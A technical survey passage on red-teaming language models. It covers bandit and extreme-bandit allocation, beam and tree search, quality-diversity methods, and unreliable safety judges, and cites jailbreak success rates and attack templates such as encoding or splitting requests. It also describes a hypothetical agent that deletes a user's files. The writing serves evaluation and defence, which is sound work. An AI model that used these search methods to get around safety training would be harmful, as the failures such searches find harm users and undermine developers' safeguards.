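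Zymet and colleagues ran 10,000 tests per method on each of three target models. On Llama-3-70B, random combinations succeeded in 8.8% of tests, a version of the system that favoured exploration in 15.5%, and a version that favoured known successes in 45.0%. On the other two models, favouring known successes raised the success rate from 25.2% to 56.7% and from 18.3% to 55.8%. They also report gains over random combination on their measures of diversity, so learning from past results does not always narrow a search. However, these measures cover the variety of attacks, not the severity of the responses.

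In *Red-Bandit*, Ziakas, Loo and colleagues (2025) explicitly aim for the highest average reward. Their system chooses among ten styles of prompt, and a safety classifier gives each response a reward of 1 if it is unsafe and 0 otherwise. With one attempt per request on GPT-4o, one version of the system scored 29.8% and a competing method scored 48.2%. With ten attempts, the system scored 93.3% and the competing method 82.4%. The system had to use early attempts for learning. For these figures, Ziakas and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the response contained none of a list of refusal phrases, so harmless answers can count as successes.

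Since every unsafe response earns the same reward, a style that often produces mildly harmful answers earns more on average than one that occasionally produces a catastrophic answer. Using a severity score as the reward would help only partly, because frequent mild failures could still average a higher score than rare catastrophic ones.

### The highest average and the worst case

Suppose a tester has two sources. Source A produces a failure of severity 3 in 30% of tests, and source B produces a failure of severity 10 in 1%. All other tests have severity zero. The mean severity is 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, so a search for the highest average should choose A. But giving A more tests will never reveal the severity 10 failure, which only B produces.

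B has a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of producing the severe failure at least once in 300 tests, but a 9.6% chance in ten. A rule that switches to A after ten tests of B without a failure will therefore miss the severe failure more than 90% of the time.

The table compares four ways to allocate 300 tests. The Thompson sampling row is a rough calculation for a version that starts with no history and counts every failure equally.

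| Allocation | Tests of B | Expected number of failures | Chance of finding the severe failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests to A | 0 | 90 | 0% |
| Thompson sampling | about 13 | about 86 | about 12% |
| Even split | 150 | 46.5 | 78% |
| All tests to B | 300 | 3 | 95% |

Thompson sampling is designed to find as many failures as possible, and it nearly does. Splitting the tests evenly finds about half as many but is more than six times as likely to find the worst one. A search within a conversation can also miss the worst failure if it drops branches after a few low scores.

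Using B alone is a good choice only for a tester who already knows what B can do. In about 60% of cases, B produces no failures in 50 tests, and in those cases its record looks exactly like that of a harmless source. In practice, the tester has to learn about the sources while searching for the most severe result.

### Searching for the maximum

Vincent Cicirello and Stephen Smith introduced this problem in 2005. Researchers now call it the *extreme bandit* or max K-armed bandit problem, where K is the number of sources. The aim is to make the largest single result as large as possible, and the total does not matter. The usual measure of performance is *extreme regret*:

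extreme regret = (expected maximum from using only the best source) − (expected maximum from the search).

In the two-source example with 300 tests, the expected maximum is 9.5 if the tester uses only B. Thompson sampling has an expected maximum of about 3.8 and an extreme regret of about 5.7. Splitting the tests evenly gives an expected maximum of about 8.5 and an extreme regret of about 1.1.

Carpentier and Valko (2014, posted online in 2026), in *Extreme bandits*, proposed an algorithm called ExtremeHunter. It estimates the *tail* of each source, meaning how quickly results become rarer as they become more extreme. It assumes that the tail approximately follows a power law:

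P(severity > x) ≈ Cx^(−α).

The constant C sets how common large values are overall, and α sets how fast they die out. If α is 2, doubling the severity makes a result a quarter as likely. If α is 3, it makes the result an eighth as likely. The source with the smallest α has the heaviest tail and eventually produces the largest values. With n tests, the expected maximum is approximately

(nC)^(1/α) × Γ(1 − 1/α),

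where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. With C equal to 1, a hundredfold increase in tests multiplies the expected maximum by 10 if α is 2 but by only about 4.6 if α is 3.

ExtremeHunter first tests every source a minimum number of times. It then estimates α and C for each source, adds a margin in the source's favour to allow for uncertainty, and calculates the expected maximum over the whole budget. It runs the source with the highest expected maximum, updates the estimates and repeats. Unlike Thompson sampling, it extrapolates from moderately large results to larger ones that have not yet been observed.

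Carpentier and Valko tested this on three simulated sources. One returned zero 80% of the time, but its other values had the heaviest tail of the three. Its mean was 2.2, and the highest mean among the others was 3. A standard mean-seeking algorithm eventually concentrated on the source with the highest mean and performed worse than ExtremeHunter. In another simulation, the source with the heaviest tail also had the highest mean, and the mean-seeking algorithm identified it sooner than ExtremeHunter did. ExtremeHunter outperformed the mean-seeking algorithm on real network data, where the task was to find the largest bursts of activity among five laptops.

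The theoretical guarantee holds only if a power law describes the tail well and α exceeds 1. The tester also has to supply a lower bound on how quickly each tail approaches the power-law shape, because that speed cannot be estimated from the results. The initial phase has to be long enough too. With the setting that Carpentier and Valko used in their experiments, its required length grows with the sixth power of the logarithm of the budget. For a budget of 10,000 tests, that power is about 610,000, which the formula multiplies by an unknown constant. Unless the constant is very small, the guarantee applies only to budgets far larger than those of most red teams.

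### Simpler algorithms with weaker assumptions

In *Max K-armed bandit*, Achab, Clémençon and colleagues (2017) showed that, with a large enough budget, ExtremeHunter almost always settles on the best source right after the initial phase. They therefore proposed ExtremeETC, which makes the estimates once and gives all the remaining tests to the source with the best estimate. It has the same theoretical guarantee and needs far less computation.

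Later algorithms do not estimate α. Comparing the largest result from each source would favor sources with more tests, because they have had more chances to produce a large value. The Max-Median algorithm, from *Extreme Bandits using Robust Statistics* (Bhatt, Li and Samorodnitsky, 2021), corrects for this. If the least-tested source has 20 results and another has 200, it compares the largest of the 20 with the tenth largest of the 200. It usually chooses the source with the larger value, but sometimes picks one at random, and does so less often as the search goes on.

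In *Efficient Algorithms for Extreme Bandits*, Baudry, Russac and Kaufmann (2022) divide each source's results into equal batches, take the largest result in each batch, and compare sources by the median or another quantile of these maxima. One freak result then has little influence. They prove that, with large enough batches, the chance of preferring the wrong source falls exponentially as the number of batches grows. They mainly assume that one source has a dominant tail, meaning that its results exceed every level above some severity more often than each other source's do, by at least a fixed factor.

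Even this method needs many tests. For the version that explores first and then commits to one source, Baudry and colleagues recommend a batch size equal to the logarithm of the budget, and a number of batches equal to the square of that logarithm. For a budget of 500 tests, that is about 240 tests per source, so comparing two sources would use almost the whole budget.

The quantile also has to suit the failure. In the two-source example, these settings would divide B's tests into about 39 batches of six. Each batch would have about a 6% chance of containing the severe failure, while each of A's batches would have about an 88% chance of containing a failure of severity 3. The median of the maxima discounts rare results, including the one the tester wants to find. It would be 0 for B and 3 for A, so the search would commit to A.

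### Why no method can guarantee the worst case

In *No Regret Bound for Extreme Bandits* (2015), Nishihara, Lopez-Paz and Bottou proved that such problems are unavoidable without assumptions about the sources. The best source in an extreme bandit problem can depend on the budget, whereas in an ordinary bandit problem it is always the one with the highest mean. In the two-source example, A has the higher expected maximum for up to 35 tests, and B has the higher one for 36 or more.

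Splitting tests between sources can also work better than giving them all to any one source. With 100 tests, the expected maximum severity is 3.0 if all of them go to A and 6.3 if all go to B. With ten tests of A and 90 of B, it is 7.1, because the tests of A almost guarantee a severity of at least 3 even if B produces nothing.

Their main result measures regret in tests. For any allocation method, there is some set of K sources for which, at arbitrarily large budgets, the method needs about K times as many tests to do as well as someone who knew the best source for that budget. An even split does no worse, since it gives the best source one test in every K. So in the worst case, learning from past results is no better than dividing the tests equally.

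The proof uses sources whose extreme results come at a series of levels, each far rarer than the one before. Each level belongs to one source, chosen at random, so knowing which source produced the last level doesn't help predict which will produce the next. A language model could behave similarly if its mild and severe failures have unrelated causes, such as a weak refusal policy and a fault in how it uses tools.

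Measuring regret by the number of tests also works better for severity scales with a maximum, such as 1 to 10. Bhatt and colleagues point out that, on such scales, any method that keeps testing every source eventually reaches zero extreme regret under the usual definition. A method could take a million tests to find a severity-10 failure and still satisfy the guarantee.

Rezaei Balef, Vernade and Eggensperger (2025), in *Put CASH on Bandits*, showed that the negative result need not apply when scores have an upper limit and many of a source's tests come close to its best score. They found this pattern when studying the choice of machine-learning models and their settings, where each source is a type of model and each test tries one configuration. Their algorithm, MaxUCB, adds an exploration bonus to each source's best score so far and tests the source with the highest total. The bonus is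 large for sources with few tests and shrinks quickly as tests accumulate.

Their guarantee depends on a number, L, that measures how much of a source's distribution lies near its maximum. In their data, L was mostly above 1. For source B, with severity rescaled to run from 0 to 1, L is at most 0.01. Rare severe failures are therefore much closer to the cases behind the negative result than to those MaxUCB handles well.

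A tester can hedge by splitting some of the tests evenly between sources. If the tester splits half of the 300 tests in the two-source example this way and uses past results to assign the rest, B gets at least 75 tests. The chance of finding the severe failure is then at least 53%, compared with about 12% for Thompson sampling alone, and the expected number of failures is still about 67.

Random testing is also useful as a baseline. Nishihara and colleagues observe that a tester cannot know whether a clever algorithm beats random search without running both. They also cite a guarantee that, for any continuous distribution of scores, the best of 59 random samples has at least a 95% chance of being in the top 5%. Finding rarer failures takes many more samples.

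### Instructions that direct the search

Human testers rarely follow a bandit algorithm, but their instructions also determine where they look. Telling testers to concentrate on one kind of harm, or showing them examples of past failures, directs their effort before they run any tests. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them manual, and found that the instructions ranged from a request to find any bad behaviour to detailed lists of harms and strategies.

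They then tested how much the wording matters, using AI models as the attackers and no human participants. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises with human testers and rewrote each for three kinds of harm: physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy. For each kind, one version named only the general area, one named a narrower category and one named a specific harm. The same attacking model used all 45 versions against five target models. It made 22,500 attacks, and 20,812 of them gave usable results.

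Instructions with examples had a success rate of 21.7%, compared with 14.4% for those without. Instructions that defined the harm had a lower success rate (15.1%) than those that did not (18.7%). Short and long instructions had higher success rates (18.0% and 19.2%) than medium-length ones (14.9%). This evidence is weaker than one would expect from the number of attacks, because the examples and definitions came with the five original sets of instructions, which also differed in other ways.

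The evidence on specificity is stronger, because Feffer and colleagues varied it deliberately. Overall success rates were similar, at 18.3% for the general area, 16.1% for the narrower category and 17.3% for the specific harm. But the effect depended on the kind of harm. Naming a specific psychological harm raised the success rate from 20.7% to 22.7%, while naming a specific physical harm lowered it from 14.6% to 12.5%. On GLM-5.2, one of the target models, the rate for physical harm fell from 13.9% to 5.3%, which Feffer and colleagues attribute to the model refusing openly dangerous requests.

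A team that rewrote its instructions to raise the success rate would therefore have moved away from the specific, lethal physical harm and towards vaguer requests. The researchers counted every response that scored at least 6 out of 10 as a success, so the rates do not show whether the vaguer instructions produced equally severe failures. They repeated the experiment with a more capable model as the attacker and found the same main patterns, but people may respond to instructions differently from either model.

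## Searching step by step and dropping weak branches

Some failures appear only after several steps, such as a conversation of five messages or a prompt that an attacking model rewrites after each refusal. Testers cannot try every sequence, because ten possible messages at each of five steps produce 111,110 partial and complete conversations, so they score partial tests and extend only the promising ones. Many step-by-step searches drop a branch permanently, whereas a bandit algorithm can return later to a source it has neglected.

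### What each search keeps

In greedy refinement, the tester tries a few changes to one test, keeps the best version and continues from there. Beam search keeps several partial tests, and the number kept is called the *beam width*. At each step, the tester extends all of them, scores the results together and keeps the best ones. With ten possible messages per step and a beam width of two, five steps take 90 tests, while trying every sequence of up to five messages would take 111,110.

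Some tree searches can return to branches they passed over, while others prune the tree as it grows. Tree of Attacks with Pruning, a common red-teaming method, is of the pruning kind and closely resembles beam search. Evolutionary search keeps a population of complete tests, produces new ones by altering or combining them, and replaces those that score low.

| Search | What it keeps | What it drops for good |
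|---|---|---|
| Greedy refinement | The best version so far | Every other version |
| Beam search | A fixed number of the best partial tests | All other partial tests and everything that could follow them |
| Tree search with pruning | Branches that score well enough | Low-scoring branches and everything that could follow them |
| Tree search with backtracking | The current branch and a record of untried ones | Nothing, but the budget may run out first |
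| Evolutionary search | A population of high-scoring tests | Low-scoring tests, unless a later change happens to recreate them |

### A small tree

Suppose a tester has three opening messages, each with one possible follow-up:

| Opening | Severity after the first step | Severity after the second step | Does a beam of width two extend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | Yes |
| B | 5 | 5 | Yes |
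| C | 1 | 10 | No |

A and B could be openly harmful requests that get a partial answer at once. C could be a routine request to tidy a folder, whose follow-up leads the assistant to delete the user's files. The beam search runs five tests and reports a worst severity of 6. A sixth test would have revealed the failure of severity 10. Greedy search runs four tests and also reports 6. In both cases, the only record of C is a score of 1, which looks like evidence that the request is harmless.

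A larger tree gives the search more chances to discard the branch that leads to the worst case. If that branch has an 80% chance of surviving each round of pruning, it has only a 41% chance of surviving four rounds. Random variation in the responses adds to the risk, because one unusually mild response can eliminate a branch.

### When pruning is safe

Pruning cannot lose the worst case if the tester has an upper bound on the severity each branch can still reach and drops only branches whose bound is below the highest severity found so far. In the small tree, dropping C would be safe if nothing that followed it could exceed 6. But on a severity scale that ends at 10, a tester who knows nothing more about C has to assume that it could reach 10. The tester can't use that bound to drop a branch before the search has already found a failure of the maximum severity.

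A useful bound exists in machine translation. A translation model generates a sentence word by word, and the probability of the whole translation is the product of the words' probabilities. Each of these is below 1, so every added word lowers the product. Once a search has found a complete translation with a probability of 0.02, it can safely discard a partial one with a probability of 0.015.

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used this property to find the highest-scoring German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences. They could then separate search errors, where the search misses the translation that the model scores highest, from model errors, where the model scores a worse translation above a better one.

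Greedy search missed the highest-scoring translation for 73.6% of the sentences, and a beam of width ten missed it for 57.7%. Widening the beam to 100 made the search ten times slower but reduced the figure only to 53.6%.

Yet eliminating the search errors made the translations far worse. For 51.8% of the sentences, the model gave its highest score to an empty translation. The BLEU score, a standard measure of similarity to human translations, fell from 30.3 with a beam of width ten to 2.1 with exact search. Beam search had worked well partly because it missed bad translations that the model scored too highly.

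In red teaming, the score that guides the search plays the same role as the translation model. A more thorough search finds inputs with higher scores, but if the score is faulty, some of those inputs will be harmless. A tester who widens the search therefore needs to check whether the top results are severe.

Safe bounds are rarely available for language models because severity does not fall steadily as a conversation grows, and a harmless exchange can end in a disastrous action. Even in translation, the bound depends on how developers define the score. They often divide it by sentence length to offset the bias toward short outputs, so an extra word can raise the score. Stahlberg and Byrne had to use a separate bound for each length, and they abandoned any sentence whose search took more than a day.

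### Failures that give no warning

Step-by-step searches rely on the score rising as they get closer to a failure, but a failure with a specific trigger may not raise the score until the whole trigger is present. Suppose a model fails only when an input combines a particular language, file type, date and tool, and each has ten possible values, giving 10,000 combinations. If each correct value raised the score, the tester could settle one feature at a time and would need at most 40 tests. If the score stays at zero until all four are correct, testing 500 different combinations has a 5% chance of finding the right one.

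When all branches score the same, a search that climbs towards higher scores has no slope to follow. Researchers call this a flat landscape. Pruning can then be worse than random testing. If a beam search of width two keeps two of ten openings with equal scores, it drops the only useful one 80% of the time, and no later test can recover it.

Mitra (2026) ran an evolutionary search against four models in *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, every type of attack got the same intermediate score, so the search had no better candidates to build on. Mitra does not conclude that a larger search would also fail. The scoring may have been partly responsible, since it relied on refusal phrases and allowed only a few values. A finer score could reveal differences that this one hides. But a finer score would not help find a true trigger,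 because an input with three of the four parts correct behaves just like one with none.

### Stopping at the first success

A search can also miss the worst failure by ending too soon. Suppose each test has a 20% chance of producing a failure of severity 3 and a 2% chance of producing one of severity 10. A tester who stops at the first failure needs about 4.5 tests on average, but that failure is the severe one only 9% of the time. Running a full budget of 50 tests regardless of earlier failures raises the chance of finding the severe failure to 64%.

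A tester could instead stop only at a failure above a chosen severity, but would then use most of the budget on requests that never produce one.

Stopping a search early can also make further steps look less useful than they are. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models with several kinds of attack, including a tree search of up to three steps. On Fable 5, 247 of 477 successes came at the first step, and on Fable 5.1, 364 of 670 did. Franco concludes that additional steps bring diminishing returns, which is reasonable for the number of requests on which an attack succeeds. But the counts record when each attack first succeeded, so they cannot show whether continuing would have led to worse outputs.

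### Recovering dropped branches

The simplest remedy is a wider beam. In the small tree, a width of three finds the worst failure with one extra test. In general, the number of tests rises roughly in proportion to the width, and the translation results show that a tenfold increase can achieve little.

Restarting the search is another option. If one run has a 10% chance of finding a failure, ten independent runs have a 65% chance but use ten times as many tests. Restarts help only if the runs differ, because a search that gives C a score of 1 in every run will always drop it. Choosing some branches at random solves this problem but makes less use of the score.

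*Limited discrepancy search* (Harvey and Ginsberg, 1995) uses the score more systematically. It is based on the idea that a heuristic that fails may have made only one or two wrong choices. The method first follows the heuristic's preferred choice at every step. It then tries every path that departs from those choices once, then every path that departs twice, and so on. In the small tree, the first path goes through A, and allowing one departure adds B and C.

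Ordinary backtracking returns to the most recent decision first. If the mistake came early, the search can use up its whole budget in a part of the tree that contains no solution. Harvey and Ginsberg note that for many problems, heuristics are least reliable early in the search. The same may be true in red teaming, because it is hard to tell from a first reply where a conversation can lead. Limited discrepancy search can reverse an early decision without first trying every combination of later ones.

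Each additional departure adds many more conversations to test. With ten messages at each of five steps, there is one preferred conversation, 45 that depart from it once and 810 that depart from it twice. This is still far fewer than the 100,000 possible complete conversations. However, if the tester has to run each message to learn its score, the search needs more tests than these counts include.

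Harvey and Ginsberg calculated the benefit of their method for a tree with 30 two-way decisions, in which about one path in 800 led to a solution. When only one of the two options could still lead to a solution, their heuristic chose it seven times out of eight. The method then had an 80% chance of success after 11 paths, whereas random selection needed about 1,300. With a heuristic no better than chance, the method did slightly worse than random selection. It therefore suits a score that is usually right but sometimes badly wrong, and helps little when a trigger gives no signal.

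*Limited Discrepancy Beam Search* (Furcy and Koenig, 2005) added this kind of backtracking to beam search. The method solved more large problems than plain beam search, in a reasonable running time. It is also *complete*, meaning it will eventually find a solution if one exists. A red team with a small budget will rarely search long enough to benefit from this guarantee, so the order in which the search returns to dropped branches matters more.

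### Keeping different kinds of test

Other searches protect low-scoring branches by rewarding variety. Novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed, favours tests that differ from earlier ones and ignores their scores. It is therefore not misled when many tests score the same, but it may use most of the available tests on inputs that are unusual and harmless. It also doesn't prioritise following up a failure of severity 6 that could lead to one of severity 10.

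*Quality-diversity search* looks for failures that are both varied and severe. In its best-known form, MAP-Elites, the tester divides the possible inputs into cells by chosen features, such as topic and length. The search keeps the highest-scoring input in each cell and alters the inputs it has kept to create new tests. Because an input competes only with others in its cell, C survives despite its score of 1 if it is in a different cell from A and B, but the search must still choose C before it can build new tests from it.

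Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold of Failure*, compared MAP-Elites with other methods, allowing 15,000 queries each. They divided prompts into 625 cells according to how indirect the request was and how much authority the user claimed. The table shows, for four of the methods, how many cells contained a failure that scored above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Method | Llama-3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5-Mini |
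|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 30 | 3 | 0 |
| Tree search with pruning | 255 | 68 | 0 |
| Iterative refinement | 291 | 73 | 0 |
| MAP-Elites | 370 | 146 | 0 |

MAP-Elites had an advantage in this comparison because it is designed to fill these cells with high-scoring inputs. On GPT-OSS-20B, iterative refinement reached more cells than MAP-Elites (63% against 36%) but found failures in half as many.

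The study does not show that variety leads to worse failures. On Llama-3-8B, all four methods, including random testing, reached the maximum score of 1.00. On GPT-OSS-20B, random testing reached 0.97 and the other three reached 1.00. With so many results at the top of the scale, the score could not distinguish a serious failure from an even worse one. On GPT-5-Mini, no method scored above 0.50.

Preserving many groups of prompts also doesn't guarantee variety among the best ones. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) compared an ordinary evolutionary search with four versions that sorted similar prompts into groups, called species, and used the groups to choose which prompts to develop. Each version ran ten times, with 2,000 tests per run. In every version, the 50 highest-scoring prompts became more alike as the search continued.

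The version with the most species had a median of 89 species, and its top 50 prompts had an average score of 0.69. Another version had a median of two species but an average score of 0.80, which tied for the highest. The results varied too much between runs to show which way of forming species worked better. In the version with a median of two species, 70 of the highest-scoring prompts belonged to no species, and 34 of those came from the same starting prompt. The number of species can therefore be a poor indicator of whether the best prompts represent different failures.

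A search can visit nearly all the cells and still miss severe failures. In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) ran MAP-Elites on a simulated grid of 576 cells with known severities and treated every visited cell as repaired. After 500 tests, the search had visited 55% of the cells, and the worst remaining severity was 95% of the original maximum. That figure was the same at 82% coverage, and it was still 62% at 96% coverage.

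They also proved that the share of cells covered cannot bound the severity of the worst remaining cell, because a missing cell may be the most severe. In real searches, even a covered cell may contain inputs much worse than any the search has found there.

A real bound needs a limit on how quickly severity can change between similar inputs. Suppose severity can change by at most L for each unit of distance between two inputs. If every tested input has a severity of at most ε, and every possible input lies within distance r of a tested one, then

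worst possible severity ≤ ε + L × r.

With ε = 2, L = 4 and r = 0.5, no input could have a severity above 4. Such a bound would also let testers prune branches safely. For a language model, however, testers do not know L, and a trigger could make it very large, since changing one word might raise the severity from 0 to 10.

### Adaptive and fixed tests on frontier models

Despite these weaknesses, adaptive searches find far more failures on recent models than fixed tests do. Franco used 7,826 harmful requests and counted a success only if at least four of five independent judge models confirmed it. Besides tree search, the attacks included a single persuasive rewording of each request and six fixed templates, such as encoding the request in another alphabet or splitting it into pieces. Success rates are in per cent:

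| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, all requests | 8.5 | 5.0 | 8.8 |
| Tree search, answered requests only | 10.1 | 9.7 | 12.1 |
| Persuasion, all requests | 3.0 | 0.4 | 7.6 |
| Persuasion, answered requests only | 3.1 | 0.7 | 9.5 |
| Fixed templates | 0.17 | 0.04 | Not tested |

The rate for fixed templates counts each of the six attempts per request separately, while the one for tree search counts a whole search as one attempt. This difference explains only a small part of the gap, because the templates had 80 confirmed successes on Opus 4.8 and so succeeded on at most 1% of the requests.

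The results also show how a higher refusal rate can pass for robustness. Under tree search, Fable 5's overall success rate was about 40% lower than Opus 4.8's. But the overall rate is a product:

success rate = share of requests answered × success rate among answered requests.

The rates imply that Fable 5 answered about 52% of the tree-search attempts, compared with 84% for Opus 4.8. Among answered requests, the two models had nearly the same success rate, so Franco attributes most of Fable 5's apparent advantage to its refusing more often. With persuasion, the success rates still differed widely among answered requests, so refusals do not explain that difference.

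Refusing protects users from those particular attacks, but it also leaves the search with fewer responses to learn from. A low success rate therefore gives less information about how the model would behave if a different wording got an answer. The rates for answered requests also do not compare the models on identical inputs. If Fable 5 refused the requests most likely to produce harm, the requests it answered would have been easier to handle safely.

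Franco tested Fable 5.1 later than Fable 5, with a different attacking model and, in the tree search, a different model to score the branches. Some of the apparent decline from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 could therefore come from a stronger attacker or better pruning decisions.

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *CART*, also found more failures with adaptive tests than with existing test prompts sent unchanged. Their system, from Microsoft Research, uses Thompson sampling to choose among risk categories, and an attacking model writes each new test after seeing earlier results. Every target model for which the paper has a comparison failed more often under the adaptive tests, both in ordinary conversations and in simulated tasks with tools.

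The size of the gain depended heavily on the attacking model, so a failure rate from such a search reflects the attacker as well as the target. One experiment tested Kimi K2.6 as the target with 49 combinations of attacker and judge. Failure rates ranged from 8.1% to 77% with adaptive search and from 0% to 5.5% with the unchanged prompts. Averaged over the judges, the adaptive rate was 12.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the attacker and 57.8% with GPT-5.5.

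This comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from learning during the search, because the adaptive tests also had a capable model rewriting the prompts. The rewriting alone might have exposed many of the failures. A control with the same rewriting and budget but no access to earlier results would separate the two effects. Zhang, Lv and colleagues recommend a similar comparison for future work and acknowledge that their results lack confidence intervals.

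Their system also shows why the share of tests spent on a category does not measure that category's prevalence. A run of 99 tests began with one test in each of 12 categories, none of which found a failure. The 13th test gave the first positive score. Of the 87 tests after the initial round, 58 went to two categories, four times as many as an even split would have given them.

The concentration of tests on some branches reflects where failures seemed likely during the search, not how often they occur in use. It also affects the number of failures the search records. If the model fails 10% of tests in each of two categories, and one category gets 50 tests while the other gets five, the search will find on average five failures in the first and 0.5 in the second. Dividing failures by tests corrects for the unequal number of tests, but the rate still applies only to the attacker's prompts.

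## Judges that steer the search and misread results

An adaptive search usually uses the judge in two ways. During the search, the judge's scores determine which source gets the next test or which branch survives. At the end, its verdicts determine how many failures the testers report. Unlike an error in the final count, which affects one finding, an error during the search also affects every test that follows.

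### How one error spreads

Because the search uses the judge's verdicts to choose where to test next, it leaves regions where the judge misses failures and keeps returning to regions where the judge reports failures that aren't real.

Suppose a tester has two sources. Source A produces a real failure in 5% of tests, but the failures are subtle and the judge recognises only one in five. Source B never produces a failure, but its outputs contain alarming words and the judge wrongly flags 10% of them. The record then shows a failure rate of 1% for A and 10% for B, and a search that follows the record will favour B. The table gives the expected results of 500 tests:

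| | Even split | 90% of tests to B |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures produced | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| Outputs flagged as failures | 27.5 | 45.5 |
| Flagged outputs that are real failures | 2.5 (9%) | 0.5 (1%) |

The steered search reports about two-thirds more failures while producing a fifth as many.

A wrong verdict in the middle of a conversation changes what the attacker does next, so the same attacker can produce different conversations with a noisier judge. *ATTCK-R* (2026), which describes a system for attacks over several messages, acknowledges that its error analysis leaves out this effect because it models only errors in the final verdicts. A judge that misreads one conversation may also misread others with a similar structure. This is a particular problem for adaptive searches, which produce more tests like the ones that scored well.

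A search that optimises for a judge's score also optimises for the judge's false alarms, as *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) points out. After people checked the outputs flagged in the paper's own judge-guided attack, the corrected success rates were lower, but the attack still clearly produced more harm than the method it was built on. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), by contrast, human ratings of how harmful the outputs were stayed largely flat as several older attacks progressed.

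A judge can agree well with people overall and still steer a search poorly. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, used a judge to pick the best of four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference ratings, but its choices captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought over random ones. Much of the agreement came from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing among responses to the same prompt. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27, and the judge gave equal scores to 67% of pairs. In a separate test with two responses per prompt, having the judge compare them directly raised the captured improvement from 21% to 61%. The study measured the quality of ordinary chatbot responses, not harm, but a search that chooses among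 variants of one harmful request makes the same kind of choice.

### How many flagged failures are real

The share of flagged outputs that are real failures is the judge's *precision*. It depends on three numbers. *Sensitivity* is the share of real failures that the judge flags, the *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless outputs that it flags, and *prevalence* is the share of all judged outputs that are real failures. By Bayes' rule,

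precision = (prevalence × sensitivity) / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate).

Take 10,000 outputs with a prevalence of 1% and a judge with a sensitivity of 90%. There are 100 real failures, and the judge flags 90 of them. The rest depends on the 9,900 harmless outputs:

| | False-positive rate of 30% | False-positive rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures flagged | 90 | 90 |
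| Harmless outputs flagged | 2,970 | 99 |
| Precision | about 3% | about 48% |

Making the judge more sensitive would hardly help. Even if it caught all 100 failures, its precision would still be about 3% in one case and 50% in the other.

A false-positive rate of 30% is plausible. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, give it as a rough figure for simple scorers that look for patterns such as an agreeable opening phrase. One red-teaming tool reported many successful jailbreaks, but when they inspected these, most were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase.

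Precision also rises as a search moves towards real failures, because they make up more of the outputs tested. At a prevalence of 10%, the judge with a 1% false-positive rate has a precision of 91%. This assumes that the false-positive rate stays the same. A search that moves towards outputs the judge misreads will raise that rate, and testers who measured it on ordinary outputs will not see the increase.

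*A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests that judges can do much worse on the outputs of attacks. It collected human labels for more than 6,600 outputs from four target models and five kinds of attack. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, four safety judges were often close to the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. At least one judge's scores hardly separated the two groups at any threshold, so changing the threshold would not have fixed this.

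However, people labelled only outputs that another judge had already flagged, so the sample contained few of the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The result therefore shows how well judges re-check flagged outputs, not their accuracy on everything a search produces.

A second judge that sees only the flagged outputs can raise precision. In an example from Noumi and colleagues, prevalence is 5% and the first judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 30%, which gives a precision of 14%. Adding a second judge with a sensitivity of 85% and a false-positive rate of 10% raises precision to 57%. At a prevalence of 1%, the same two judges would reach a precision of only about 20%. The second judge also rejects some real failures, so overall sensitivity drops from 90% to about 77%.

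These gains depend on the judges making independent errors. A second judge that repeats all of the first one's mistakes adds nothing. Noumi and colleagues therefore recommend using a judge from a different provider, or one that examines a different kind of evidence, rather than a second prompt to the same model.

They also found that some tools record an output as harmless when the judge could not evaluate it, for example because the provider blocked the response. Real failures are probably more common among these outputs than among the rest. If a judge detects 90% of the real failures it evaluates but cannot evaluate 40% of them, its overall sensitivity is only 54%. Testers can avoid counting unscored outputs as harmless by reporting them as a separate category.

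### When the same judge ends the search

False alarms do the most damage when the search stops at the first output the judge accepts. In *REPRO*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) describe an evolutionary search that works this way. It uses one judge model, Qwen3-8B, to score candidates, to determine when to stop searching on each harmful request, and to measure the success rate. The reported rate was 100% on all 36 target models in the main evaluation. Alotaibi and Ahmed explain that if the judge wrongly accepts a response, the system counts the request as solved and never returns to it. The errors therefore accumulate in the reported rate.

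With enough attempts, this stopping rule can produce a success rate near 100% for a model that never fails. Suppose the judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless responses as successes, independently each time. The chance of at least one such error on a request is 21% after 24 responses, 80% after 161 and 99% after 500. In the runs for which Alotaibi and Ahmed kept query records, the median was 24 queries per request and the mean was 161. A 100% success rate alone therefore cannot rule out that their successes were false, though these figures do not show that they were.

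They checked the judge, Qwen3-8B, by having GPT-4 and a Mistral model re-judge 365 stored responses. Their text describes Qwen3-8B as the strictest of the three, but in their published counts, as labelled, it accepted the most responses as successful attacks, with 237 compared to 223 for the Mistral model and 189 for GPT-4. The sampling plan called for about 70% successful attacks, which supports the labels. Qwen3-8B's share is 65% if the labels are right and 35% if successes and failures are swapped.

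If the labels are right, GPT-4 rejected 54 of the 237 responses that Qwen3-8B accepted, or 23%. This removes the main evidence that Qwen3-8B was not too lenient. The 23% is not an estimate of how many reported successes were false, because GPT-4 also makes mistakes and the sample covered only five of the 36 target models.

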